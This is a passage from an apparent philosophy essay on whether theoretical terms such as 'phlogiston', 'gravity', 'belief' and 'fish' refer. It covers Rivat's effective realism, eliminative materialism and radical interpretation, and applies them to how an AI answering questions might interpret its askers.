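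### Rivat's test for whether a term refers

Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, applies the same idea to reference. He starts from Psillos's causal descriptivism, which he thinks makes it too easy for "ether" to refer and too hard for "gravity" to refer.

Psillos takes "ether" to refer to the electromagnetic field because the field carries light waves and stores their energy, as the ether was supposed to. But Maxwell's ether was also supposed to be mechanical and made of molecules, and the field is neither. Rivat argues that if we drop those properties, the remaining description is so vague that "ether" might equally refer to a region of spacetime full of photons.

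In Newton's theory, gravity is a force that acts at a distance, while in general relativity gravitational effects spread locally through curved spacetime. These core descriptions conflict, so "gravity" can't fit both. Yet we still seem justified in saying that a relation between two massive bodies causes a stone to fall near the Earth.

Rivat's remedy is to restrict every part of the test to the range in which the theory is accurate. A term refers to x if:

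- people use the term to pick out x as the cause of some observed phenomena, and x belongs to the domain in which the theory is accurate;
- x fits the theory's core description of how it causes them; and
- that description concerns only what happens within this range.

Rivat's clearest example is the atomic nucleus. Around 1910 Ernest Rutherford and his colleagues fired positively charged particles at thin metal foil, and a few bounced back. Rutherford could calculate from the particles' energy how close they had come to the centre of a gold atom, which showed that the atom's positive charge lay within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres of the centre. The experiments supported the description "a tiny, massive, charged thing at the centre of an atom", and that was enough for "nucleus" to refer. They couldn't show whether the nucleus had parts or was a mere point, so on Rivat's account neither idea helped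 determine what the word referred to.

By this test, "gravitational force" refers. It picks out a relation between slow, low-density bodies that are far apart, and Newton's formula gives its strength, perhaps with a few corrections. "Luminiferous ether" doesn't refer, because its molecules belonged to a scale that no nineteenth-century experiment could reach. But physicists could refer to light waves, because interference patterns gave them good evidence that light behaves like a wave over larger distances.

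One might object that Rivat has left content out of the description of gravity, just as Psillos did with the ether. Rivat takes the core description of a term as given, so a different description could reverse either verdict. The history gives Rivat some support, since Newton publicly declined to say what causes gravity, whereas Maxwell insisted that light needs a material medium.

The range of "phlogiston" can't be given on a single scale such as distance or energy, so Rivat defines it more loosely, by the kinds of substance chemists had tested, the reactions they had studied, and the weights and volumes involved. Within that range, they had clear evidence that burning bodies exchange something with their surroundings. He thinks they could have referred to that something as a "principle of combustion" if they had left open whether bodies emit it or absorb it. But they held that bodies emit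 it, and some also supposed that it was lighter than air, to explain why metals gain weight when heated. They couldn't test either claim independently, so "phlogiston" refers to nothing.

This verdict depends on which substances we include, since the description nearly fits charcoal on an open hearth. Anyone can calculate how the error for gravity grows with height, but no formula determines which substances phlogiston theory covers. Even the more cautious term "principle of combustion" wouldn't help with the log, because asking "How much of the principle of combustion does this log contain?" assumes that the principle is in the log, which the cautious chemist would have left open.

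### Can we know the range in advance?

An answerer that holds the successor theory can calculate where the old one fails. It would also like to know which parts of its own theory to trust, and Stanford challenged realists to identify those parts. Some philosophers think modern particle physics provides a way to do this.

Williams (2019), in *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, takes from the philosopher William Wimsatt the general rule that we should believe in what is robust, meaning what people can detect or derive in several independent ways. Jean Perrin argued for molecules like this in the early twentieth century, when quite different experiments gave him similar values for the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. Williams's own example comes from physics, where continuous space and time are often replaced with a grid of points to make calculations manageable. If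 physicists put a theory of one fermion (a type of particle that includes the electron) on such a grid in the simplest way, the equations describe sixteen. The fifteen extra fermions vary with the spacing of the grid and the method used to build it, but the original one does not, so physicists treat the fifteen as products of the method.

Fraser (2018), in *Renormalization and the Formulation of Scientific Realism*, relies on the renormalization group, a set of methods for working out how small-scale details affect behaviour at larger scales. Models with very different small-scale dynamics make almost the same predictions for today's particle colliders. The success of those predictions is therefore no evidence for what any one model implies about the smallest scales, and physicists can know this before a successor theory arrives. To work out what we should believe instead, Fraser suggests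 looking at what the models share at larger scales, but he admits that describing this precisely remains a central challenge.

Ruetsche (2018), in *Renormalization Group Realism*, doubts that such methods defeat the pessimistic induction, and argues that they only force the sceptic to retreat a level. The calculations compare many possible theories, but all of them are quantum field theories. If the true successor is of a kind nobody has thought of, the calculations don't show that it would leave the physics at larger scales unchanged.

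This doubt is serious for what an answerer should believe, but it matters much less for what the answerer can say about falling stones. People have measured how stones fall from towers, and any successor to Einstein's theory will have to agree with those measurements. "A stone dropped from this tower gains speed at 9.8 metres per second every second, to within 1%" is therefore a safer claim than "gravity is the curvature of spacetime".

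### Does an accurate formula make the force real?

A formula can be accurate even if the things it mentions don't exist. Saatsi (2022), in *(In)effective realism?*, raises this objection to the philosopher Matthias Egg's view that realists should accept whatever does the predictive and explanatory work in an effective theory. Egg had compared gravitational forces to viruses, which don't appear in fundamental physics either. Saatsi replies that nothing in particle physics contradicts the existence of viruses, whereas general relativity does contradict Newton's concept of gravitational force. Newton held that a force accelerates a falling stone, but in Einstein's theory the stone is moving freely, and gravity disappears from the point of view of anyone falling beside it.

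Saatsi compares the force to absolute simultaneity. Suppose two bells 1,000 km apart ring at the same moment for someone standing beside a railway line between them. For a passenger passing at 30 metres per second, they ring about a third of a nanosecond apart. A careful physicist concludes that treating absolute simultaneity as real causes errors too small to matter, not that it is real for slow trains.

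Robertson and Wilson (2023), in *Theoretical Relicts*, defend some entities of superseded theories. They restrict the old theory to the range where it works and reinterpret it as a more abstract description of what the new theory describes in detail. They keep its entities only if the old theory still explains something better than the new one. Newton's mechanics passes because it explains better than relativity why a football missed the goal. Phlogiston theory fails because modern chemistry explains everything of interest at least as well. They think this also avoids Saatsi's contradictions, because they keep only what one can recover from the new theory.

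They assume that only true claims can explain. Someone who thinks useful fictions can explain things may accept Newton's account of the football and still deny that there is a force. It also seems possible to explain the ball's path without deciding whether gravity is a force, since the explanation needs only the rate at which the ball falls.

Daniel Dennett gave a more general defence of higher-level things in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns". His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, move diagonally across the grid. Gliders don't appear in the rule, but someone who tracks them can predict what will happen far faster than someone who calculates every cell. Dennett argued that such a pattern is real because it allows a much shorter description than a list of all the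 cells. David Wallace extended this to physics. He argues that a tiger is a pattern in the behaviour of particles, and that tigers are real because including them lets zoologists explain and predict so much. Ladyman and Lorenzetti's *Effective Ontic Structural Realism* combines several versions of realism about effective theories into a similar view, that what exists depends on the scale one is describing.

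By this standard there is a real pattern behind "gravitational force", since one short formula describes the paths of footballs, moons and comets. Phlogiston theory also had a real pattern behind it, the pairing of oxidation and reduction, yet there was no such substance as phlogiston. A real pattern therefore justifies claims about the pattern itself, but not everything that people once believed about what produces it.

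Saatsi seems right that accuracy alone doesn't show that gravitational force exists, but many answers don't require the force to exist. If someone asks how hard the Earth pulls on a one-kilogram stone, an AI that accepts general relativity can say "9.8 newtons" and mean the reading on a spring balance. But if they ask whether the Earth really pulls the stone, a more accurate number won't help, and the AI has to explain what replaced the force.

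### A value, a range and an error

"Falling bodies accelerate at 9.8 metres per second per second" is false if it means exactly 9.8 everywhere. "They do so to within 1%, anywhere on Earth from sea level to a height of 20 km, if air resistance is negligible" is true. Stating the range and the error turns an approximation into a truth, and a follower of Galileo could understand every word of it. (Rivat (2020), in *Representation and Realism in the Age of Effective Theories*, goes further and suggests that we treat truth itself as relative to a range of scales.)

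To construct such an answer, let V be the value the old theory gives and W the value its successor gives for the corresponding quantity. The relative error is |V − W|/W. The answer's range is all the conditions in which this error stays below what the asker can tolerate, so the answerer has to know or guess what the asker needs the figure for. Someone timing a dropped stone with a stopwatch can tolerate an error of 1%, but someone using gravity readings to look for oil underground can't.

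The same method works when a word has two candidate referents. A proton's proper mass and relativistic mass differ by less than 1% at speeds up to about 14% of the speed of light. At those speeds, "The proton's mass is 1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ kg, to within 1%" is true whichever of the two "mass" refers to.

An old theory's terms may also work only for certain kinds of process. If we take caloric to be heat, it is conserved when a hot stone warms water in an insulated bucket, but not in a steam engine, which turns some of it into work. An answer about buckets or stoves can therefore use the word "caloric", with a warning that caloric is not conserved in engines.

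### A question with no range

This method fails when the successor theory contains no W. Robertson and Wilson give two questions that they think arose only from an abandoned theory, not from observation. One is "How much phlogiston is there in this air?", but that example is less clear than they suggest. Phlogiston chemists thought that air which had absorbed a lot of phlogiston would soon put out a candle, so someone answering the question can at least say how much oxygen is left.

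Their other question, "Is the Earth at absolute rest?", is a better example. Newton thought that space itself provides a standard of rest. But under his own laws, if everything in the universe moved one kilometre per second faster in the same direction, every measurement would come out the same. Relativity has no absolute rest at any speed or distance, so neither "yes" nor "no" is even approximately right under any conditions. Adding a margin of error, as in "Yes, to within one kilometre per second", doesn't help, because there is no true absolute speed to approximate. The answerer has to say that rest is always relative to something, and can then add that the Earth moves at about 30 km per second relative to the Sun, and the Sun at about 370 km per second relative to the radiation left over from the early universe.

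## Could words for beliefs, desires and pains turn out to refer to nothing?

No answer to "Is the Earth at absolute rest?" is even approximately true. Eliminative materialists think the same may hold for "Does she believe it will rain?" They hold that our ordinary understanding of the mind is so mistaken that some of the states it assumes, such as beliefs and desires, do not exist.

### Churchland's argument

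The best-known case for this view comes from the philosopher Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. (Propositional attitudes are states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is so.) It has three premises:

1. Everyday talk about beliefs and desires belongs to an empirical theory, usually called folk psychology.
2. That theory is a poor one, and probably false.
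3. A completed neuroscience will replace it and will contain nothing that we could identify with beliefs.

To support the first premise, Churchland points out that people use rough laws to predict what others will do. For example, if someone wants to stay dry, believes that carrying an umbrella will keep her dry and can carry one, she will carry one, unless she has a conflicting desire or a better plan. He compares such laws with those of physics, which relate the numbers in phrases such as "has a mass of 3 kg". Psychological laws relate the propositions in phrases such as "believes that it will rain". He concludes that "belief" gets its meaning from these psychological laws, as other theoretical terms do from the laws of their own theories.

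For the second, he makes three complaints about folk psychology. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how a fielder catches a ball. It has also stagnated. People once used it to explain the wind and the sea, to which they attributed anger. They have since restricted it to humans and the higher animals, but they explain human behaviour hardly any better than Sophocles did. Lastly, folk psychology, unlike neuroscience, doesn't fit together with chemistry and evolutionary biology.

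The first complaint is weaker than it looks, because few people ever used beliefs and desires to explain sleep. The last is more serious and leads to the third premise. Churchland imagines a future neuroscience that describes brain states as solids in a space of four or five dimensions. A sentence that someone sincerely accepts would be like a shadow of one of these solids, carrying some information about it but omitting most. He offers this as a possibility, and claims only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination.

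### A network with no separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, gave a more specific reason to doubt that beliefs exist. They argued that common sense treats beliefs as separate states, each of which has a content and can cause things by itself. For example, it makes sense to us that Henry could wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

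In their other example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. According to common sense, there is a fact about whether he relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

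Ramsey and his co-authors then trained a small neural network, a set of simple connected units, to classify 16 sentences such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs" as true or false. They coded each sentence as 16 ones and zeros, one for each input unit. The input units fed four hidden units, which fed a single output unit. Training adjusted the strengths of the connections until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answer for "Cats have legs", which was not among the 16.

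No part of the network stored "Dogs have fur". Every answer depended on many connections, and each connection helped with many sentences. When the team trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", many of its connections differed from the first network's, and none of the differences corresponded to the extra sentence. If human memory works like this, nothing in Clouseau's head is his belief about the hotel, and it makes no sense to ask whether that belief caused his inference.

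The philosopher Andy Clark proposed that a belief caused the inference if Clouseau would not have drawn the inference without it. In *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), Stich replied that this test fails when a person has two sufficient reasons for the same conclusion. Suppose that only the belief about the train caused the inference. If Clouseau had lacked that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion.

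Ramsey and colleagues argued only that *if* memory works like their network, there are no beliefs. They conceded that finding a hidden separate code for each sentence would undermine their argument. Work on much larger networks gives that possibility some support. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed the weights in one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while most of its answers on unrelated matters stayed the same. But changing one answer doesn't show that the model stored that fact separately, and findings about language models may not hold for brains.

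### Can beliefs be defended?

Many people first object that eliminativism refutes itself. They argue that a statement has meaning only if it expresses a belief, so if there are no beliefs, "There are no beliefs" is meaningless and can't be true. Churchland replies that this argument relies on a theory of meaning that already assumes beliefs exist. He compares it to a seventeenth-century defence of vital spirit, the substance that supposedly made things alive. According to that defence, anyone who denies that vital spirit exists would, if he were right, have none, so he would be dead and his denial could be ignored. Churchland's reply answers the charge of contradiction, but eliminativists must still explain, without mentioning beliefs, how an assertion differs from a noise.

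A better defence is that folk psychology works. If a friend agrees to meet you at the station at noon on Friday, she will probably be there, and no neuroscientist could have predicted that by examining her brain. Churchland grants that this success is remarkable, but phlogiston theory was successful too, even though phlogiston doesn't exist.

Other critics reject the inference from "neuroscience has no place for beliefs" to "there are no beliefs". *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* observes that quantum physics doesn't vindicate our belief in tables and chairs, yet doesn't imply that there are none. *What Price Neurophilosophy?* makes the same point about classical genetics, which doesn't reduce to molecular genetics but shouldn't be eliminated for that reason. This seems to answer Churchland's third complaint. It doesn't answer the argument from networks, whose premise is that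 folk psychology contradicts the better theory, not merely that it can't be reduced to that theory.

Functionalists say that a belief is anything that plays a certain role between perception and action, whatever it is made of. Churchland objects that an alchemist could have saved his theory in the same way. Alchemists thought that a spirit called mercury made metals shine and melt. When chemistry found no such spirit, they could have said that "ensouled by mercury" only ever meant being disposed to shine and melt. Churchland adds that the same trick would save phlogiston.

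This comparison supports his opponents' view more than he allows. "Rich in phlogiston" corresponded to something real about how substances react, even though phlogiston did not exist. Similarly, "She believes it will rain" could be true of a person even if nothing in her brain is the belief.

Some philosophers deny that folk psychology is a theory at all. Bogdan (2015) argues that it is a social practice of gathering and sharing information about one another, with no commitment to any particular design of the mind. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, warn that the phrase can mean either what people say about the mind or whatever in their heads enables them to predict each other. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that eliminativists need only the weaker premise that we have a concept of belief which ascribes certain properties to beliefs.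 If nothing has those properties, eliminativists can still argue that there are no beliefs, whether or not the concept is part of a theory. Bogdan's point is then best taken as a claim that the concept doesn't require beliefs to be stored separately.

Lewis's account of theoretical terms gives another way to avoid the conclusion that "belief" refers to nothing. On his account, a word can name whatever comes near enough to fitting its theory. Separate storage is one of many things people assume about beliefs. They also assume that evidence produces beliefs, that beliefs combine with desires to produce actions, and that people can usually report their beliefs. A state that fitted every assumption except separate storage might well be near enough for "belief" to name it.

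### Why Stich changed his mind

Suppose neuroscientists establish that human memory works like the small network. On a strict descriptive theory of reference, "belief" would then refer to nothing, because nothing would fit what people say about beliefs. The philosopher William Lycan prefers a causal theory. He expects "belief" to refer to some information-bearing state that mature psychology will discover, even if that state has few of the properties that common sense gives it. On his view, the neuroscientists would have shown that we were wrong about what beliefs are.

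In 1990 Stich and his co-authors objected that Lycan's standard implies that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. They thought the right theory of reference was stricter than Lycan's, but loose enough that the planets Ptolemy described still exist, even though he was badly wrong about how they move.

A year later Stich, who had made a case against belief in a 1983 book, called this response a mistake. He asked what makes a theory of reference correct. Philosophers test such theories against people's judgements. If the biblical story of Jonah had grown out of exaggerated tales about one man, while a different man had survived three days inside a fish, most people judge that "Jonah" would name the first man. Philosophers count this in favour of the causal theory. So a theory of reference describes the unspoken rules people use to make these judgements, and those rules may not cover every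 case.

Stich proposed an exercise in which you take a theory you accept, imagine scientists replacing its claims one after another, and ask at each step whether its central term still refers to anything. He reported that most people who try this stop having a clear opinion once the theory is seriously wrong, though he admitted that he lacked the data for a really persuasive case. If he is right, the worse folk psychology turns out to be, the less determinate it is whether "belief" refers, and eliminativism would be neither true nor false.

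Stich also argued that even if there were an answer to whether "belief" refers to anything, it would hardly matter. The causal chains that link "Rebecca" to his daughter, "water" to water and "quark" to quarks have little in common, except that people count them all as reference. We could group the chains slightly differently and call the result REFERENCE*. "Belief" might then REFER* to something even if it refers to nothing, and Stich saw no reason to care about one relation more than the other.

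This second argument seems to go too far. The rule that British drivers keep to the left is also arbitrary, but everyone on the road needs to know it. Similarly, someone who answers a question has to follow the asker's rules for using words, however untidy. But Stich's argument does show that in a borderline case, "There are no beliefs" may be more informative about the word "belief" than about the brain.

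### From words to things

Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, turned this doubt into a general objection. They describe a common way of arguing that has three steps. A philosopher adopts a theory of reference, uses it to show that a word does or doesn't refer, and concludes that the thing does or doesn't exist. The last step needs a principle such as this:

> Something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it.

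They accept the principle, because a relation that violated it could not be reference. But the descriptive and causal theories identify reference with different relations, which link "belief" to different things, so at most one of the theories can satisfy the principle. A philosopher who relies on either theory has to show that it satisfies the principle, and they know of nobody who has tried.

Bishop and Stich make the same complaint about Kitcher, who infers from what Priestley's tokens of "dephlogisticated air" referred to that some of his statements were true. This inference also needs a principle connecting reference with truth, and Kitcher doesn't show that the relation he describes satisfies it. Kitcher suggested in reply that scientists argue in much the same way. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier inferred from the orbit of Uranus that there was another planet, then worked out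 where it would appear and how bright it would look. Bishop and Stich answer that a very well-confirmed theory supported each step of the astronomers' reasoning.

Philosophers can also get some confirmation for their theories of reference by testing them on words whose reference or failure to refer is undisputed. A strict descriptive theory fails on "electron" and a simple causal theory fails on "phlogiston", while Psillos's combination of the two does better. But whether "belief" refers under his theory still depends on whether the core description includes separate storage, and the undisputed words don't settle that.

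An eliminativist could also argue, without relying on claims about what words refer to, that every belief is a separately stored state, that the brain has no such states, and that there are therefore no beliefs. Bishop and Stich's objection doesn't apply to this argument. But Lycan would deny the first premise, which brings back the disagreement about what is essential to belief.

An answerer can often avoid the problem by describing the things themselves. For example, they can truthfully say, without a theory of reference, that the gas in Priestley's jar makes a candle burn better than common air does.

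### Do mental categories match the brain?

A cognitive ontology is a list of the mental processes that scientists assume exist, such as memory, attention and fear. Russell Poldrack showed in 2006 that one familiar category, language, only loosely matches Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with it. In a large database of brain-imaging results, the area was active in about 19% of the comparisons that involved language and about 8% of the others. If the odds that a person is using language start out even, learning that the area is active should raise the probability only to about 69%.

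In 2021 Elizabeth Beam, Poldrack and colleagues had a computer derive new categories from the text and data of nearly 20,000 brain-imaging articles. The links between these categories and parts of the brain held up better in articles set aside for testing than the links in experts' frameworks did. This is a good reason to revise the experts' frameworks, but it isn't evidence that any word in them refers to nothing, since a mental process need not have a brain region to itself.

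The dispute over emotions is similar. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that fear has no circuit of its own and that the brain constructs each episode out of more general processes. A rare disease had destroyed the amygdalae, the brain structures that scientists most often associate with fear, of a woman known as S.M. She showed almost no fear of snakes or spiders, but in a 2013 experiment she panicked when she inhaled air containing 35% carbon dioxide, so at least some fear doesn't need the amygdala. On the other side, software can classify brain scans by which of several emotions a person is feeling, and it is right more often than chance. Barrett and her colleagues reply that the patterns it uses are statistical averages, which need not be present in any single episode.

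Both sides accept that people are afraid, but they disagree about whether fear is one kind of thing. If it isn't, "fear" may be like "weed", a word that refers to real things but that scientists don't need. Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, argues that the founders of eliminativism cared mainly about how scientists should revise or retire psychological concepts, and that any denial that something exists comes later, if at all. On this reading, eliminativism gives no reason to stop answering "yes" when asked whether a child is afraid of the dark.

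### Pain and illusionism

Illusionists about consciousness deny that experiences have an inner felt quality beyond what the brain does. Closer To Truth's *Eliminative Illusionism* explains that, on this view, someone who says "I feel pain" really is undergoing brain processes that create the illusion of such a quality.

"Pain" has two candidate referents. One is the felt quality, which illusionists say doesn't exist. The other is the state that injuries cause and that makes people cry out and protect the injured part, which illusionists and their critics both accept. An illusionist can therefore answer "yes" to "Is she in pain?" and recommend the same painkillers as someone who believes in the felt quality. Critics object that pain can't be an illusion the way a mirage can, because if it seems to hurt, it hurts. Illusionists reply that seeming to hurt is a brain process that doesn't require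 a felt quality.

Even apart from this dispute, "pain" may cover both a sensation and the distress that comes with it. Some patients who take morphine report that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Ordinary talk doesn't separate the two, so "Is he still in pain?" may have no plain answer. A nurse can instead say that he still feels it but doesn't mind it.

### Why these words are harder to give up than "phlogiston"

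Chemists can describe everything that happens to a burning log without the word "phlogiston", but courts would find it harder to stop talking about beliefs. In English law, someone who takes an umbrella because she believes she has a legal right to it isn't dishonest, and so isn't guilty of theft. Psychiatrists diagnose delusions from what patients believe, and it is hard to define a lie without mentioning what the speaker believes.

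The law's need for "belief" doesn't show that the word refers to anything. British law punished people for witchcraft until 1736, though there were no witches. But a jury deciding whose umbrella the defendant believed she was taking can look at the name on it and at what people had told her, and its conclusion will help to predict what she does with the next umbrella she finds. Calling a woman a witch didn't help to predict her behavior in this way. The case that "belief" refers rests on its success in prediction.

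The role of these words does affect how much harm a mistake would do. Into the 1980s, some surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because doctors doubted that newborns felt pain. Nobody suffered in that way when chemists gave up phlogiston. Churchland himself thought scientists could abandon the concept of belief without noticeably changing everyday talk.

Someone who asks "Does she believe it will rain?" usually wants to know whether she will take an umbrella, cancel the picnic, or say that it will rain if asked. If a belief is a real pattern in what a person does and says, as Dennett holds, then the answer "yes" can be true no matter how her brain stores information.

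A harder question is whether she took the umbrella because she believed it would rain or because she believed the sun would burn her. If she believed both, and if human memory works like the small network, this question may have no answer. Courts face the same kind of question when they decide whether an employer dismissed a woman because he believed she was stealing or because he knew she was pregnant. Someone answering could still report how he had treated other employees he suspected of theft, and whether he would probably have kept her if she had not been pregnant. But Clouseau's case shows that knowing what people would have done in other circumstances doesn't always settle which belief they acted on.

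## How should an AI work out what an asker means?

Suppose a man calls herring, sharks and whales fish. He shows an AI a photograph and asks, "Is this whale a fish?" The true answer is yes if he uses "fish" for any finned animal that lives in water, but no if he uses it as zoologists do, in which case he is wrong about whales. The AI has to work out both what he means and what he believes from the same evidence, mostly what he says.

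### Finding meanings and beliefs together

Philosophers call the general form of this problem radical interpretation. In an early version that W. V. O. Quine described in 1960, a linguist who knows nothing about the local language hears a speaker say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" when other animals appear. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that the speaker's answers would fit "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" equally well, because whenever a rabbit is present, so is part of one. Quine concluded that there is no fact about whether the word refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts.

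People accept a sentence as true partly because of what it means to them and partly because of what they believe. An interpreter who knew either could work out the other, but at the start he knows neither. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, gives the example of two friends watching a ketch sail by. One says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but differ in where the smaller one stands. She may have misjudged the position of the smaller mast. But if she has good eyesight and a clear view, she more likely sees the mast correctly and uses "yawl" differently from her friend.

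Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. He proposed six constraints on the answer. For example, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, he should normally say what he believes, and fairly simple rules should generate the meanings of his sentences. Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from everything Karl does, and then his language. He thought Davidson relied too much on speech. An AI in a text conversation usually has to rely on the asker's words too, although they may reveal what the asker is doing, such as writing a school essay or filling in a customs form.

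### Charity and humanity

To get started, an interpreter needs an assumption, usually the principle of charity, which *Charity Goes Deep* (Avramides, 2025) traces to a 1959 paper by Neil Wilson. In Wilson's version, a name refers to whatever makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. Davidson argued that an interpreter has to assume a speaker is right about most things, because otherwise he can't match her sentences to the world, and so can't identify her mistakes either. He should therefore look for as much agreement as possible, while leaving room for errors he can explain.

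In *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973), Richard Grandy objected to maximising truth. In his version of the martini example, Paul looks at a man whose glass holds water and calls "the man with a martini" a philosopher. Out of Paul's sight, a philosopher really is drinking a martini. Taking Paul to mean the second man would make his statement true, but Paul has never seen him. Grandy instead proposed the principle of humanity, which Kitcher later used to interpret Priestley. Under this principle, we assume that a speaker thinks much as we would in his place. Anyone might mistake the water for a martini, so we should say that Paul did.

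The two principles are closer than this example suggests. Davidson could also call Paul's mistake explicable. On Lewis's version of charity, we should ascribe to a speaker the errors we would have made with the same evidence and training, which is nearly Grandy's rule. But the simple version of charity still matters, because an AI could easily follow it by searching for whatever referent makes the asker right.

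### Why Lewis added naturalness

An interpreter who can choose any referents can too easily make a speaker's sentences true. Davidson imagined that "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and that "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true, and the interpreter can reinterpret the other words to match. In 1977 Putnam generalized Newman's objection, arguing that some assignment of referents will make almost any consistent theory true. The simple version of charity can't exclude such assignments, because they make the speaker right about everything.

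One could reply that a word refers to whatever has the right causal connection with its use. Putnam answered that this only adds another claim to the theory, and that some strange interpretation of "causal connection" will make that claim true too. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thought this confused meeting a constraint on reference with making a sentence about the constraint true under some interpretation. If reference requires a causal connection, a word's referent must actually have that connection with the word's use.

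Lewis favoured naturalness as the constraint. Call something "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Pieces of gold have something in common that grue things don't, so Lewis thought gold was a better candidate for a word to refer to. The most natural properties are those of basic physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them from those. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between choosing natural referents and making the speaker's beliefs true, though Lewis admitted that there is no exact rule for trading one against the other.

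In *Putnam's Paradox*, van Fraassen (1997) calls Lewis's position "anti-nominalism" because it requires classes to be real and some to be natural. He thinks a speaker can avoid Putnam's conclusion without this position, since she can't coherently doubt that "cat" in her own language refers to cats. This argument helps an AI less, because the AI has to interpret someone else's language.

### The whale under each rule

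The table shows four candidate referents for the man's word "fish" and which animals each one includes.

| Candidate referent | Herring | Shark | Whale | Cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finned animals that live in water | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vertebrates other than amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ray-finned fishes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Jawed vertebrates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

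The man calls the first three animals fish but not the cow, so only the first candidate makes him right every time. By the simple version of charity, his word refers to finned water animals, and the answer to his question is yes.

Naturalness gives a less definite result. Many biologists regard a group as natural only if it is a complete branch of the evolutionary tree, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. Lungfish are more closely related to cows than to herring, so no complete branch contains all the fish but leaves out the land vertebrates. The ray-finned fishes are a complete branch but don't include sharks, while the branch of jawed vertebrates also includes cows and humans.

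Lewis wouldn't automatically choose a branch, since he also wanted to make the speaker's beliefs true. The second candidate, which is roughly what zoologists mean by "fish", makes the man wrong only about whales, and we can define it as one branch with a smaller one removed. The first makes him right about all four animals, and its members share a way of moving through water. It is hard to say which candidate strikes the better balance, and they give opposite answers to his question.

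To apply humanity, we have to ask how he came to call whales fish and how he uses the word. Suppose he has seen whales only from a distance and thinks they breathe through gills and lay eggs. Anyone with his evidence might think so. The best explanation is that he means what other people mean by "fish" and is wrong about whales, so the answer is no.

Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, reports that Linnaeus separated whales from fish because whales have lungs and warm blood, but still defines a whale as "a spouting fish with a horizontal tail". He is right about the animal but uses "fish" more widely than Linnaeus did, so if he asked whether a whale is a fish in his sense, the answer would be yes.

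The purpose of a question can also matter more than the asker's knowledge of anatomy. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was "fish oil", which by law had to be inspected for a fee. A leading naturalist testified that whales are not fish, but the jury decided the law covered whale oil. A merchant who asked "Is this whale a fish?" the following week probably wanted to know whether he owed the fee.

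The man with the photograph also gives some evidence of what he means by asking the question. If he used "fish" in a sense of his own, he would already know whether it covered whales. His asking suggests that he defers to others about the word, which favours the zoologists' sense. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis concedes that he had stated Karl's problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind. How the people around the man use "fish" is relevant too.

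### Does the remaining indeterminacy matter?

Davidson doubted that an interpreter can always separate an unusual belief from an unusual use of a word. Suppose someone calls emeralds blue. We can say that by "blue" she means green, so her statement is true, or that she means blue and has a false belief about emeralds. Davidson thought either interpretation would do if we interpreted the rest of what she says to fit it, just as we can measure temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius.

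For someone answering questions, this case is harder than the one about Rome. The answer to "Is Rome a city in Italy?" is still yes if "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles to the south, provided we reinterpret every other word to match, so the AI doesn't have to rule out that strange interpretation. But the answers to "Is this emerald blue?" and "Is this whale a fish?" depend on the interpretation.

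Lewis refused to believe that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still ascribe different beliefs. He wrote that if someone proved they could, this would show only that we hadn't found all the constraints. He accepted a milder indeterminacy, in which no interpretation fits perfectly and several compromises are about equally good. If we know only which animals the man calls fish, his case seems to be of this kind. Dennett is less confident that more constraints would help. He holds that two interpretations may predict a person's behaviour equally well, with no further fact about which is correct.

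In *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, Robert Williams (2007) argued that naturalness is the best reply to arguments like Putnam's, and that it follows from Lewis's general account of what makes a theory simple. But he also found that if the world is complex enough and a language simple enough, naturalness could make the language's words refer to the wrong things.

In his 2020 book *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams defends a revised version of the programme, on which the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes her most reasonable. This makes the role of naturalness less mysterious. Suppose the man sees gills on a herring and a shark and infers that the next fish he catches will have them. His inference is more reasonable if "fish" refers to animals that breathe in the same way, so we have a reason to exclude whales. If he infers only that fish can swim, his inference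 gives us no reason to exclude them. The kind of naturalness that matters therefore depends on the inferences he makes, and the rule gives much the same results as the principle of humanity.

### When the interpreter knows more than the speaker

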